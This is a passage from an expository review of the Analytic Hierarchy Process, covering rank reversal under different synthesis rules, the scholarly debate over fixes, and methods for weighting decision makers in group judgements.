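Adding an alternative changes the factors *k*. If they all change in the same proportion, the ratio between two old totals stays the same. Otherwise the ratio generally shifts, and a large enough shift changes the order. The new alternative need not be a copy of an old one to have an effect. In one of Schoner's examples, two alternatives tie at 0.5. The third alternative added is two thirds as good as the second on one criterion and equal to it on the other, so nobody would choose it. Adding it still breaks the tie, and the first alternative leads the second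 by 0.38 to 0.35.

Under the ideal rule, B stays ahead of A when D, the copy of B, is added. B is already the best on the first and third criteria, so its copy sets no new standard, and B leads A by 0.70 to 0.67 with or without D. But suppose that the added alternative is instead E, which is twice as good as B on the first criterion and equal to C on the other two. E becomes the standard for the first criterion, so B's score there falls from 1 to 1/2, while A's falls only from 1/9 to 1/18. A now leads B by 0.65 to 0.54, and E comes third with 0.41. Any added alternative that is more than a seventh better than B on the first criterion reverses A and B, provided that it sets no new standard on the other two.

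| Rule | A, B and C | With the copy, D | With E instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | B 0.47, A 0.45 | A 0.37, B 0.29 | A 0.40, B 0.29 |
| Ideal | B 0.70, A 0.67 | B 0.70, A 0.67 | A 0.65, B 0.54 |
| Multiplicative | B 4.33, A 4.16 | B 4.33, A 4.16 | B 4.33, A 4.16 |

The multiplicative row gives the geometric means of the original ratios. Under the multiplicative rule, rescaling a column multiplies every alternative's total by the same factor, so the order stays the same.

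### What the weight of a criterion refers to

Belton and Gear had themselves proposed the ideal rule to prevent rank reversal. Saaty and Vargas (1984) defended rank reversal itself in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, and in the same year they also gave an example in which it occurs under the ideal rule. The alternative they added matched an existing one on two of three criteria and had the highest value on the third, which shifts the standard in the same way as E does.

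Belton and Gear answered in 1985 that their critics had misread the procedure. When the standard for a criterion changes, the weight of that criterion has to change with it, so that weight times score stays the same for every existing alternative. Adding E halves B's score on the first criterion, so the weight of that criterion must double relative to the others, giving weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. B then leads A by 0.53 to 0.50, the same ratio as before E was added. But E now wins with 0.56, whereas it was third with equal weights. This difference in E's rank matters more to most decision makers than the order of A and B.

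Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process* that the revised procedure still allows reversals. They start with one alternative and give the criteria equal weights, then add the others one at a time and adjust the weights at each step. B leads A by 67 to 63 when they start from A, but A leads B by 28 to 18 when they start from B. This is not a rank reversal, because within each run A and B keep their order when the third alternative is added. The runs differ because the analyst declares A's values on the three criteria equal in one and B's in the other, and these describe different preferences. The example does show that "equally important" is ambiguous unless the analyst explains it.

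Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, made this the main charge against AHP. The method normally assumes that a person can weight the criteria without knowing which alternatives are below them in the hierarchy. Dyer found this assumption in virtually every published example of ranking alternatives with AHP, and called the resulting rankings "arbitrary". The car buyer, for instance, judged reliability to be three times as important as fuel economy without reference to any particular cars. Yet each synthesis rule gives that judgement a specific meaning, and the buyer may well have had none of these meanings in mind. Under the distributive rule, a criterion's weight applies to the combined value of all the listed cars on that criterion. Under the ideal rule, it applies to the best car's value, so the buyer was in effect comparing the reliability of car A with the fuel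 economy of car C. Under the multiplicative rule, it determines the effect of percentage changes, so one per cent more reliability raises a car's total by 0.63 per cent, and one per cent more fuel economy raises it by 0.28 per cent.

Dyer proposed fixing this by borrowing from multiattribute utility theory, which scores each alternative on fixed scales. Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, a review of 130 articles, describe the proposal as putting the weights and the scores on the same range of values. An analyst would ask the buyer how much they value going from the least to the most reliable car on the list, compared with going from the least to the most fuel-efficient. The answer rightly changes with the list. If all four cars were almost equally reliable, going from the least to the most reliable would be worth little, even to a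 buyer who cares strongly about reliability in general.

Two replies followed in the same issue of *Management Science*: Saaty's *An Exposition of the AHP* (1990) and Harker and Vargas's *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer* (1990). Dyer responded that the replies had misunderstood the proposal. Harker and Vargas, who had defended AHP's foundations in *The Theory of Ratio Scale Estimation* (1987), also objected to using an exact copy as a test. Dyer answered with a near copy of B that scores 8 instead of 9 on the first and third criteria. It is no better than B on any criterion, but adding it still reverses the order, and A leads by 0.37 to 0.30.

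On the assumption itself, Harker and Vargas conceded a good deal. In a passage that Schoner quotes, they say that ordinary AHP requires criterion weights that are independent of the alternatives, and that in other cases one must use the *supermatrix*. This is a larger table in which the alternatives also weight the criteria, so that both sets of weights come out of one calculation. Schoner asks when the condition would ever hold, and imagines three houses with known values:

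| House | Location | Size | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |

Location is worth four times as much as size in house A, but size is worth two and a half times as much as location in house B. The ratio of location to size would be the same for every house only if the columns were proportional, and then a single column would be enough to rank the houses. On this reading, the condition confines ordinary AHP to problems with one criterion. The supermatrix does recover the true values, but Schenkerman's *Supermatrix in AHP* shows that where it works, it does so by undoing the normalisation, and that a weighted sum of the original figures gives the same answer more easily.

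AHP's defenders reject this view of weights. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, say that it treats weights as scaling constants, as utility theory does, when in AHP they express importance. Their objection has some merit, since a person can sincerely say that safety matters more than comfort without having any particular car in mind. But calculating a car's total score means adding safety points to comfort points, which requires a rate of exchange between them, and saying that safety is "more important" doesn't specify that rate.

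### Remedies within AHP

Several repairs keep the pairwise comparisons but tie each weight to specific alternatives. *Referenced AHP*, which Schoner and Wedley introduced in 1989, keeps the distributive rule and uses the comparison that rule requires. The decision maker judges whether the combined location value of the listed houses is worth more than their combined size value, or less, and by how many times. For houses A and B the totals are 24 for location, 15 for size and 6 for condition, so the weights are 24/45, 15/45 and 6/45. House A then gets 30/45 and B 15/45, which is the true ratio of two. When house C joins, the totals become 44, 17 and 14, and with weights to match, the three houses get 30/75, 15/75 and 30/75. The old weights would have made A appear only about one and a half times as good as B, and better than C, although A and C are equal.

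*Linking pins* are more direct. The decision maker picks one house, say A, gives it a score of 1 on every criterion, and compares its location, size and condition with one another. The answers, 20 to 5 to 5, give weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Relative to A, house B scores 1/5, 2 and 1/5, for a weighted total of 0.5, and C scores 1, 2/5 and 8/5, for a total of 1. Ishizaka and Siraj object that the solution depends on which alternative serves as the link, and that a reversal can still occur if that alternative is removed. The choice of link makes no difference if the answers are accurate, since linking through B produces other weights but the same ratios between the houses' totals. It may matter when the answers contain errors, as they ordinarily do, and repeating the questions with a second link would show how much.

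A third repair keeps the old scores unchanged. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, give an example in which two alternatives have totals of 0.477 and 0.523. After the analyst adds a new alternative and rescales, the first two reverse order, with totals of 0.346 and 0.321, and the new one falls between them at 0.333. Wedley and Wijnmalen attribute the reversal to a change in the unit of measurement. If the analyst keeps the original unit and lets the totals add up to more than one, the old alternatives stay at 0.477 and 0.523, and the new one gets 0.684. As with E, the repair restores the old order and also moves the new alternative to first place.

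The same diagnosis applies to a related fault that Finan and Hurley found in 2002. In the example above, the first of two main criteria has a weight of 0.55, and 60 per cent of that weight belongs to a subcriterion on which the two original alternatives are equal. If the analyst deletes this subcriterion, rescales the remaining subcriteria to sum to one and leaves the main criterion at 0.55, the totals change from 0.477 and 0.523 to 0.51 and 0.49, which reverses the ranking. The main criterion has lost 60 per cent of its content and should lose 60 per cent of its weight. The two sides largely agree on this case, since Saaty and colleagues also blame the rescaling and advise keeping the criterion in the hierarchy.

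Saaty and colleagues have a similar device for new alternatives. The user sets the ideals from the first list and keeps them. Any alternative added later is compared only with the ideal and may score above 1. *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings* adds that this preserves the order unless the ideal alternative is removed. But it makes the result depend on when alternatives are added. E scores 2 on the first criterion and wins if it is added after A, B and C, but it comes third and A wins if E is on the list from the start. Two buyers with the same options and stated weights could therefore choose differently because one heard about E a week later. The decision maker can avoid this only by consciously attaching the weight to a particular ideal.

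AHP software offers both the distributive and the ideal rule. Comparion's *Ideal and Distributive Synthesis*, a software maker's help page, credits the ideal mode to Ernest Forman in 1993, though Belton and Gear had proposed the same division by the best alternative ten years earlier. In *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2001), Forman and Gass recommend the distributive rule for a closed system, where the set of alternatives will not change. For an open system, they recommend the distributive rule if other alternatives ought to influence the preference, and the ideal rule if they ought not to.

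The advice for open systems is reasonable, but the advice for closed ones is hard to defend, because it makes the better of two available options depend on whether another might appear later. Suppose the alternatives are A, B, C and the copy D. If the list is final, the user applies the distributive rule and chooses A. If a fifth alternative might be added and should not affect how the others rank, the user applies the ideal rule and chooses B.

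In Saaty's *absolute measurement*, the decision maker sets standards for each criterion, such as excellent, good and poor, and rates each alternative against them instead of comparing alternatives with each other. Adding an alternative therefore cannot affect the others, but the decision maker needs enough experience to set the standards. Schoner objects that AHP permits both this procedure and comparing alternatives in pairs. If an admissions committee compares applicants in pairs, new applications may change the order of earlier applicants, which cannot happen if it rates them against standards. Some students' admission would then depend on which technique the committee used.

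Critics have raised three objections to the multiplicative rule, and these vary greatly in strength. Saaty and colleagues call the rule absurd because raising a score between 0 and 1 to a smaller power gives a larger number. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.81 under a criterion with weight 0.3 but only 0.62 under one with weight 0.7, so the less important criterion seems to contribute more. But users of the rule multiply by these numbers and don't compare them with each other. Being half as good as the best alternative reduces an alternative's total by 19 per cent on the minor criterion and 38 per cent on the major one, so the more important criterion has the larger effect, as it should.

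Ishizaka and Siraj give a better objection. Under multiplication, someone who likes apples and pears equally would prefer five apples and four pears (20) to fifteen apples and one pear (15), even though the first option has nine pieces of fruit and the second has sixteen. The third objection, which Vargas made in 1997, is that the additive rule can recover true values that add up, but the multiplicative rule cannot. In Schoner's house example, for instance, multiplication with equal weights makes house A 16 per cent better than C, although both are worth 30. These objections hold wherever strength on one criterion can fully make up for weakness on another, but have less force where it cannot, as when a car is stylish but seldom starts.

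### Which reversals have a reason behind them

Critics of rank reversal appeal to the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on a third that the person would not choose. Economists' standard exception comes from Luce and Raiffa (1957). A diner in a strange town orders salmon instead of steak. The waiter then says that snails and frog's legs are also available. The diner detests both but switches to steak, because a kitchen that serves them can probably cook a steak well.

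Zalkind (2008), in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, builds a test from this case. The decision maker may revise every earlier judgement when a new alternative is added. A reversal is justified if it results from the revised judgements, and unjustified if the calculation produces it even though the decision maker has revised nothing. Schoner makes the same distinction and adds that a justified reversal persists after the new alternative is removed. The diner would still want the steak if the waiter came back to say that the frog's legs had run out.

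The defenders' favourite example is a woman buying a hat in the only shop in town. She finds two hats and leans towards the first, but then the shop assistant finds another copy of it. She buys the second hat instead, to avoid meeting someone wearing the same one. Saaty models this in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* with two criteria, style weighted at 0.4 and rareness at 0.6. The first hat is three times as stylish as the second, and both are equally rare at the start, so the first scores 0.6 and the second 0.4. After the copy appears, the second hat is six times as rare as the first and scores about twice as high.

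The reversal is sensible, but it does not support the distributive rule, because the woman has changed a judgement. The hats were equally rare before and are not now. If she had kept the old judgement, the distributive rule would have left the first hat ahead, by 0.37 to 0.26. With the new judgement, both rules rank the second hat first. The example passes Zalkind's test, and the critics can accept it without changing their position.

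Another of Saaty's calculations does show a reversal without changing any earlier judgement. Product A is five times as good as B on quality, B is three times as good as A on price, and the criteria have equal weight. A leads by 0.542 to 0.458. Adding a third product, equal to A in quality and half as good on price, puts B ahead of A by 0.379 to 0.338. Saaty explains that the newcomer makes A look overpriced. But the same article also describes the opposite effect as well documented. A shop whose $300 product loses to one at $150 introduces a similar product at $1,000, and customers begin to prefer the $300 one, which now looks like good value. The distributive rule cannot produce this effect. Regardless of how shoppers respond, a newcomer that shares A's high quality reduces the existing products' quality scores proportionally more than their price scores, which hurts A because its advantage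 is in quality.

Even a correct description of how shoppers choose would not settle what a decision maker should do. Schoner makes this point using Kahneman and Tversky's research, in which people reversed their choices when the experimenters described the same options as losses instead of savings. Tversky presented the work as a warning about where intuition misleads people. A method that reproduced such reversals would model customers well, but it would be a doubtful source of advice for them.

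Forman gives the defenders a stronger case. At a company, Susan is better than Jack at everything except computing, but Jack is more valued because the company badly needs that skill. When the company hires John, who can also work with computers, though less well than Jack, Susan becomes more valued than Jack. Nobody has learned anything new about Susan or Jack, and Jack would presumably regain the lead if John left. The reversal therefore lacks Schoner's symptom and is still reasonable.

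It is reasonable because John has joined the company. The three work side by side, and what each adds depends on what the others already provide. Had John applied and been turned down, Jack would be as valuable as before. A car buyer's choice resembles this second case, because the buyer takes home one car and the others don't affect how useful it is. Critics can also handle Forman's case by asking how much each person contributes to the skills the company still lacks, and changing that judgement when John arrives. Schoner similarly argues that scarcity should be a criterion if it matters. Saaty and colleagues reply that a criterion for how many similar alternatives exist would make every score depend on all the alternatives, which contradicts the independence that rating methods assume. That is a problem for those methods but hardly for AHP, since Saaty's own treatment of the hats includes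 such a criterion.

The defence of rank reversal is weaker when only one alternative can be chosen. Schoner imagines someone choosing a summer activity by enjoyment and exercise, who ranks tennis above golf. Hiking is then added as an option and scores the same as tennis on both criteria. Under the distributive rule golf may now win, although this person prefers both tennis and hiking to golf in a direct comparison. Saaty and colleagues justify such reversals only when the uniqueness of the preferred alternative matters. Uniqueness is not a reason to play tennis, so by their own account this person should use the ideal rule.

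Pérez, in *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* (1995), argues that rank reversal is undesirable but does not by itself invalidate AHP, and that users need to identify the situations the method suits. The distributive rule is easiest to justify when the alternatives will exist together, such as staff in a team or projects in a shared budget, and even then the weights should refer to their combined value. When only one alternative will be chosen, linking pins or an ideal rule with deliberately anchored weights are easier to defend.

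### Reversals within a single table

Changing the synthesis rule does not prevent reversals that arise before synthesis. Ishizaka and Siraj give a matrix of five alternatives, *a* to *e*, with an acceptable consistency ratio of 0.07. The decision maker judges *b* twice as good as *a*, yet *a* has the higher priority, 0.341 to 0.313, because *a* is judged four times as good as *e* and *b* only equal to it. Without *e*, *b* leads by 0.421 to 0.344. Row geometric means produce the same reversal, since the row products for *a* and *b* are 30 and 16 with *e*, and 7.5 and 16 without it. The multiplicative rule therefore prevents reversal only if the ratios within each table stay the same, which inconsistent judgements do not guarantee.

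Ishizaka and Siraj propose catching such conflicts while the person is still answering. With *n* items, *n* − 1 answers can be chosen freely. Every later answer can be checked against the value implied by a chain of earlier ones, and their program warns the user if the two differ too much. In the example, *a* is half as good as *b* and *b* equals *e*, so *a* should be about half as good as *e*, and an answer of 4 would immediately trigger a warning. The decision maker still makes the final choice. This seems wise, because in the experiments that Ishizaka and Siraj cite, people preferred the priorities from their own inconsistent answers to those from automatically corrected ones.

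*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, from December 2025, describes a rank reversal caused by changing the number that stands for "more important", with no alternative added or removed. In a NASA exercise for the planned Gateway station in lunar orbit, astronauts compared 20 features of a living module and recorded only which of each pair was more important, or that the two were equal. NASA's manual coded "more important" as 2. For the first six features, the eigenvector puts trash removal just ahead of a room table, 0.163 to 0.162. With the same answers but 6 in place of 2, the table leads by 0.147 to 0.137. The order switches somewhere between 3 and 4. The row geometric mean, whose ranking such changes of scale cannot alter, ties the two at every value.

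Saaty's consistency test gives some protection here. If the analyst picks 2, the matrix has a consistency ratio of 0.08 and passes. With 3 the ratio is about 0.2, and with 6 it is above 0.6, so a user applying the test would have rejected the matrix before the two features changed places. But the astronauts' answers are the same in every case, and whether they count as consistent depends on the number the analyst picked. Neither side's arguments could justify this kind of reversal, because the decision makers have learned nothing and their options are the same.

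## Deciding how much weight each decision maker gets

A group that gives its members unequal weight needs a reason for doing so and a way to turn that reason into numbers. The office choosing a shared car has at least four possible reasons. The manager signs for the car and answers for the choice (authority). The driver will spend the most time in it (stake). The mechanic understands engines (expertise) and may also have a record of predicting which cars would break down (past accuracy). These reasons favour different people, so the office has to decide which reasons should count before it can set any weights.

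A person's expertise can justify extra weight on some judgements but not others. A mechanic's expertise is relevant to how often a car will break down, because that is a question of fact. How much reliability is worth compared with style is not a question of fact, so the mechanic has no better claim than the driver to judge it. Most of the procedures below give each person a single weight for the whole hierarchy, so they don't account for this difference.

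### Importance and reliability

Smarandache, Dezert and Tacnet (2010), in *Fusion of sources of evidence with different importances and reliabilities*, distinguish a source's reliability from its importance, as Dezert and colleagues do. They treat reliability, the ability to be right, as an objective property that can vary with circumstances, as when a sensor works badly in poor weather. Importance is subjective, and the designer of the process can set it to any value for any reason. In their example, politicians, scientists and military officers have to make a serious decision together, and the designer may want the President's voice to count most, even if a scientist in the group is more reliable in the field concerned.

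In this example, rank and knowledge belong to different people, so they are easy to tell apart. Giving the scientist less say does not imply that the scientist is probably wrong. Doubt about a source's reliability is a reason to leave the question more open, while low importance is only a reason to let other views prevail. The two discounting formulas described in later sections reflect this difference.

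Weight given for expertise is harder to classify as importance or reliability. Saaty (2012), in *Getting Priorities from a Crowd*, advises assigning priorities to people when their ability and expertise differ, and adds that a judge's priority "represents their power". By Smarandache and colleagues' definitions, such a weight is importance because a designer grants it, but the designer's reason for granting it is reliability. The two overlap because importance is defined by who sets the weight and reliability by what the weight measures. Koksalmis and Kabak (2019), in *Deriving decision makers' weights in group decision making*, a review of 55 papers, simply write that weights show "importance or reliability".

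Even when the numbers don't show why a weight was given, the reasons can be distinguished by asking what evidence would change it. If several cars that the mechanic recommended broke down, a weight given for expertise should fall. The manager's weight for carrying the responsibility would stay the same after any number of bad purchases, at least until someone else took over the budget. The same question guards against double counting. Smarandache and colleagues allow a source to have both an importance factor and a reliability factor, and a designer who raises both because the mechanic knows cars counts the same fact twice.

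### A convenor, or a hierarchy of members

The simplest procedure is for a convenor to assign the weights. This works best when the weights reflect authority, since an organisation has usually settled its ranks already. Weights based on expertise depend on what the convenor considers expertise, and a convenor who prefers one alternative can give more weight to the people who support it.

The convenor can change the result without changing the weights. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with six experts and four alternatives. All six experts rank the first alternative highest, and with equal weights it leads the second by 0.369 to 0.307. A dishonest organiser then adds two experts who lobby for the second alternative and mark down its main rival. With weights still equal, the second alternative now wins by 0.335 to 0.266.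 Choosing the panel is therefore also a way of assigning weights, since anyone left out gets a weight of zero.

Saaty suggested using a separate hierarchy to weight the members, which makes the convenor's reasoning visible. As Forman and Peniwati (1996) describe it in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, the members take the place of the alternatives, and the criteria are factors such as expertise, experience, previous performance, persuasive ability and effort on the problem. Somebody compares the members in pairs on each factor, and the resulting priorities become their weights. The choice of factors matters a great deal. For instance, counting persuasive ability gives more weight to people who win arguments, who already have an advantage in any discussion before the vote.

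Forman and Peniwati ask who should make these comparisons. If the group accepts one person as a judge of all the others, that person can make them. Otherwise the members have to judge one another, and those judgements need weights too. Weighting them equally would avoid another round of weighting, but a group that thought its members unequal on the main question may find it odd to treat them as equals here.

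In *Group Decision Making with Dispersion in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Scala, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015) discuss a variant in which members set the weights together and each may veto their own weight. They object that vetoes bring politics into the process, and that people who hardly know each other cannot judge each other's value. The veto protects members from insulting weights, but it also gives the most stubborn member the best bargaining position.

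### Members rating one another

Ramanathan and Ganesh (1994), in *Group-preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, wanted a method for large groups and for questionnaires, where nobody is in a position to assign weights. Theirs uses only the members' opinions of each other and ends the regress by requiring the two levels to agree. Each member compares all the members in pairs, which gives a set of priorities for the group. These sets form the columns of a matrix *M*. If *w* holds the true but unknown weights, the weighted average of the members' opinions is *Mw*. This average is itself an estimate of the weights, so it should equal *w*:

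*w* = *Mw*

The weights are thus an eigenvector of *M* with eigenvalue 1. Since the entries of *M* are positive and each column sums to one, Perron's theorem again guarantees exactly one positive solution whose weights sum to one.

Suppose the three people in the office rate one another as follows, with each person's opinions in one column:

| Weight for | Manager's view | Mechanic's view | Driver's view |
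|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mechanic | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Driver | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Averaging the columns with equal weights gives 0.333 for the manager, 0.433 for the mechanic and 0.233 for the driver. But the mechanic now has the most weight, so the mechanic's column should count for more. Averaging the columns again with the new weights gives 0.323, 0.453 and 0.223. After a few more rounds, the weights settle at 0.317, 0.460 and 0.222. Another round leaves the manager's weight unchanged, since 0.5 × 0.317 + 0.2 × 0.460 + 0.3 × 0.222 = 0.317.

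Members gain weight under this method when highly rated colleagues rate them highly. They can also gain weight by rating themselves highly, and they gain more this way than they would under a plain average. If the driver claims to be nine times as important as each colleague, the most that Saaty's scale allows, the driver's column becomes 1/11, 1/11 and 9/11, and the other two columns stay the same. A plain average would raise the driver's weight from 0.233 to 0.406. The eigenvector raises it from 0.222 to 0.524, a majority, because the driver's self-rating counts for more as the driver's weight rises, which raises the weight further.

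Both colleagues give the driver a rating of 0.2. If the driver's self-rating is *s*, the driver's weight *d* satisfies *d* = 0.2(1 − *d*) + *sd*, so *d* = 0.2/(1.2 − *s*). As *s* approaches 1, so does *d*, and only the upper limit of the rating scale prevents the driver from holding all the weight.

An obvious repair is to delete the self-ratings and rescale each column. With the original opinions, the weights are then 0.318 for the manager, 0.369 for the mechanic and 0.312 for the driver. The driver can no longer raise their own weight directly, but can still raise it slightly by favouring whichever colleague rates the driver more highly. Rating the mechanic nine times as important as the manager raises the driver's weight from 0.312 to 0.317. In a group this small, however, deleting the self-ratings removes most of the difference between the members' weights, including any part of the mechanic's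 high self-rating that was deserved.

Forman and Peniwati note that the equation uses the same weights for judging colleagues and for judging the alternatives. They consider the method reasonable only if these weights should be the same. In the office they probably should not be, because the mechanic may know the most about cars and the least about what the other two know.

The assumption is more plausible in the case that *My part is bigger than yours* (Kułakowski and Szybowski, 2024) examines, where coauthors of a paper have to divide a prize according to their contributions. Those who did most of the work usually also know best who did the rest. Each coauthor judges everyone's share, including their own, and each coauthor's judgments are weighted by the share that coauthor ends up with. This gives Ramanathan and Ganesh's equation if the judgments are averaged arithmetically, but geometric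 averaging has no such simple solution, so a computer has to search for the shares.

Two of their examples, each with five members, show who gains influence. In one, the first and fifth members give each other 9/13 of the credit and everybody else, themselves included, 1/13. The other three members rate everyone equally. Kułakowski and Szybowski report arithmetic shares for the allied pair of 0.222 each under equal weights and 0.226 each under the eigenvector, which suggests that the alliance gains them little. These figures are too low because the other three members' ratings were entered as columns of ones and not rescaled to sum to one. When each of those ones is replaced by one fifth, the pair get 0.274 each under equal weights and 0.317 each under the eigenvector, which gives them 63 per cent of the total weight.

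In the other example, four members each give the fifth between 58 and 70 per cent of the credit, while the fifth gives two thirds to the second. Equal weights give the fifth member a share of 0.546 and the second 0.186, and the eigenvector gives them 0.432 and 0.334. Kułakowski and Szybowski conclude that the will of the majority effectively limits the fifth member's influence. This holds for the fifth member's own share, but 0.288 of the second member's 0.334 comes from the fifth member's opinion alone. Kułakowski and Szybowski leave resistance to manipulation for future research, though it is the main thing a group would want to know about before dividing money this way.

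### Weights calculated from the answers

Other methods ask nobody about the members and infer the weights from the answers they have already given about the alternatives. Janković and Popović (2019), in *Methods for assigning weights to decision makers in group AHP decision-making*, compare several on the same data. Twenty judges ranked five possible assessors of drivers' work: a superior, a dispatcher, a colleague, a client and the driver being assessed. The weights of four of the judges show how much the methods differ:

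| Judge | Equal | Closeness to group ranking | Competence score | Consistency | Consistency and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 9 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| 17 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.095 | 0.089 |

In the consistency column, each weight is inversely proportional to the judge's consistency ratio. Judge 17, with a ratio of 0.01, gets five times the weight of judge 3, with a ratio of 0.05, even though both pass Saaty's test comfortably. A judge with a ratio of zero would get infinite weight. The last column adds a measure of how far the answers are from the ratios the priorities imply, which is largely a second measure of inconsistency.

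Coarse answers are easier to keep consistent than careful ones. Judge 9, for example, rated four of the five assessors equal on knowledge of the work and each of them five times as good as the client. These answers are perfectly consistent but draw hardly any distinctions. A judge who wants more weight can also decide on the priorities first and then answer each question with the ratio of the two priorities involved. Kułakowski and colleagues, who use inconsistency to detect manipulators, quote Forman's remark that a person can be "perfectly consistent but consistently wrong". They reply that someone with many alternatives, little time and questions in random order is unlikely to lie consistently. That may be true in a supervised session, but the difficulty of lying gives no protection against a judge whose answers are honest and coherent but mistaken.

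Weighting by closeness to the group rewards agreement. Koksalmis and Kabak found that similarity-based methods were the most common in their review. Amenta, Lucadamo and Marcarelli (2020), in *Computing a common preference vector*, explicitly aim to strengthen the majority's preference and reduce the influence of extreme opinions. Kułakowski and colleagues justify the approach by arguing that honest and professional judges should roughly agree, so an outlier is probably dishonest or unprofessional.

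The argument has some force when a question has a right answer and the judges err independently, because accurate judges will then cluster around that answer. It fails when most of the judges share a mistake, or when one of them knows something the others don't. A scientist at the President's table who was the only one to have read the data would be an outlier. When the judgements express preferences, an outlier just wants something different. Of the twenty judges, only judge 7 put the dispatcher above the superior, and judge 7 received the lowest weight for closeness. The method also depends on most judges being honest. If the dishonest organiser had added seven lobbyists instead of two to the six experts, the experts would have become the outliers.

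All five sets of weights give the same ranking for Janković and Popović's judges, because every judge except judge 7 put the superior first or level with the dispatcher, and all twenty agreed on the order of the other three. The choice of method matters more for groups that disagree more, and a weight based on agreement is hardest to justify for those groups.

Scala and colleagues designed their method for such a group. At a nuclear power company, five experts compared four influences on the maintenance schedule for spare parts. Their answers on all six pairs were too scattered to pass a statistical test for averaging, and most of the experts declined to revise them, because they believed the answers described their own sites accurately. Scala and colleagues took the logarithm of every answer and made a table with a row for each pair and a column for each expert. They then found the *first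 principal component*, which is the weighted combination of the columns that varies most from row to row. Its coefficients have squares that sum to one, and these squares served as the experts' weights:

| Expert | Variance of log answers | Coefficient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.543 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.742 | 0.551 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.384 | 0.148 |

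The method gives more weight to experts who give strong answers. Expert 2, whose answers varied least, gets almost no weight, and an expert who judged every pair equal would get none. The component also favours experts whose answers rise and fall with those of the dominant experts, so two experts with similar variances, such as 4 and 5, can have very different weights. Anyone who understands this can increase their own weight by answering with nines and ninths.

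Squaring the coefficients exaggerates the differences between them. Dividing the unsquared coefficients by their sum would give expert 2 a weight of 0.025, more than ten times the weight that squaring gives. Squaring also removes minus signs, so an expert whose answers ran directly against the main pattern could receive a large positive weight. In the method's favour, the weights become equal when the experts agree completely, and the company's leaders reacted positively to them. But nothing in the calculation connects a wide spread of answers with knowledge of spare parts, and the leaders' approval is weak evidence of such a connection.

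### Weights from past accuracy

A coherent but mistaken judge can do well under all of these methods. Identifying such a judge requires questions with known answers. In the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991, an analyst asks experts *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values, which the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to 20 questions should fall into these ranges in numbers close to 1, 9, 9 and 1.

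The calibration score is the probability that an expert with correct ranges would show a mismatch at least as large as the observed one. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert can be well calibrated while giving wide ones. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the experts' combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

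There is some evidence that the scores track knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, a 2022 paper on Bayesian estimation, describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions. It also criticises a comparison of Cooke's weights with equal weights for judging both by the same formula and seed questions that had set Cooke's weights. This favoured Cooke's method and could not show how well the weights would work on new questions.

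For the shared car, an analyst could ask the mechanic and the driver seed questions about the repair costs of cars the firm has already sold, and use their scores to weight their views on reliability. No seed question could do the same for their views on style. Group members could answer strategically here too, because the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, according to earlier critics cited by Calleo. Stating one's real beliefs therefore may not give the best expected score.

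Calleo is concerned that seed questions are often related. Suppose that all 20 questions are about repair costs in a year when the price of parts jumped unexpectedly. Most of the true costs will lie above the mechanic's middle values, and the mechanic will look badly calibrated because of a single surprise. The usual calculation treats the 20 results as independent. In Calleo's simulations, it rejected up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts in a test that should have rejected 5 per cent. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also reanalysed 45 published studies, assuming that related questions had reduced the effective number of questions by a factor of 1.25 to 2. Correcting for this moved more than 5 per cent of the total weight between experts in 29 to 44 per cent of the studies.

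## Combining weighted judgements in ordinary AHP

Once a group has set its members' weights, it can combine their work in two ways. In *aggregation of individual judgements* (AIJ), the group merges the members' answers pair by pair and derives priorities from the merged matrices, as if one person had filled them in. In *aggregation of individual priorities* (AIP), each member works through the whole hierarchy alone, and the group then merges their final priorities.

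### Choosing a route

Forman and Peniwati, in a 1996 conference paper and a 1998 journal version, base the choice on the kind of group. If the members set aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation, the group behaves like a new individual and should merge judgements. If the members have different values and each acts in their own right, the group should merge priorities. The office would therefore use AIJ if its three members are choosing a car on the firm's behalf, and AIP if each wants the car that suits them best.

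Saaty advised AIP for experts and AIJ for novices. Forman and Peniwati cite this advice with approval, but it can conflict with their own criterion. A panel of engineers working for one firm, for example, consists of experts but also acts as a unit. Their criterion is easier to defend because it depends on whose preferences the result should express.

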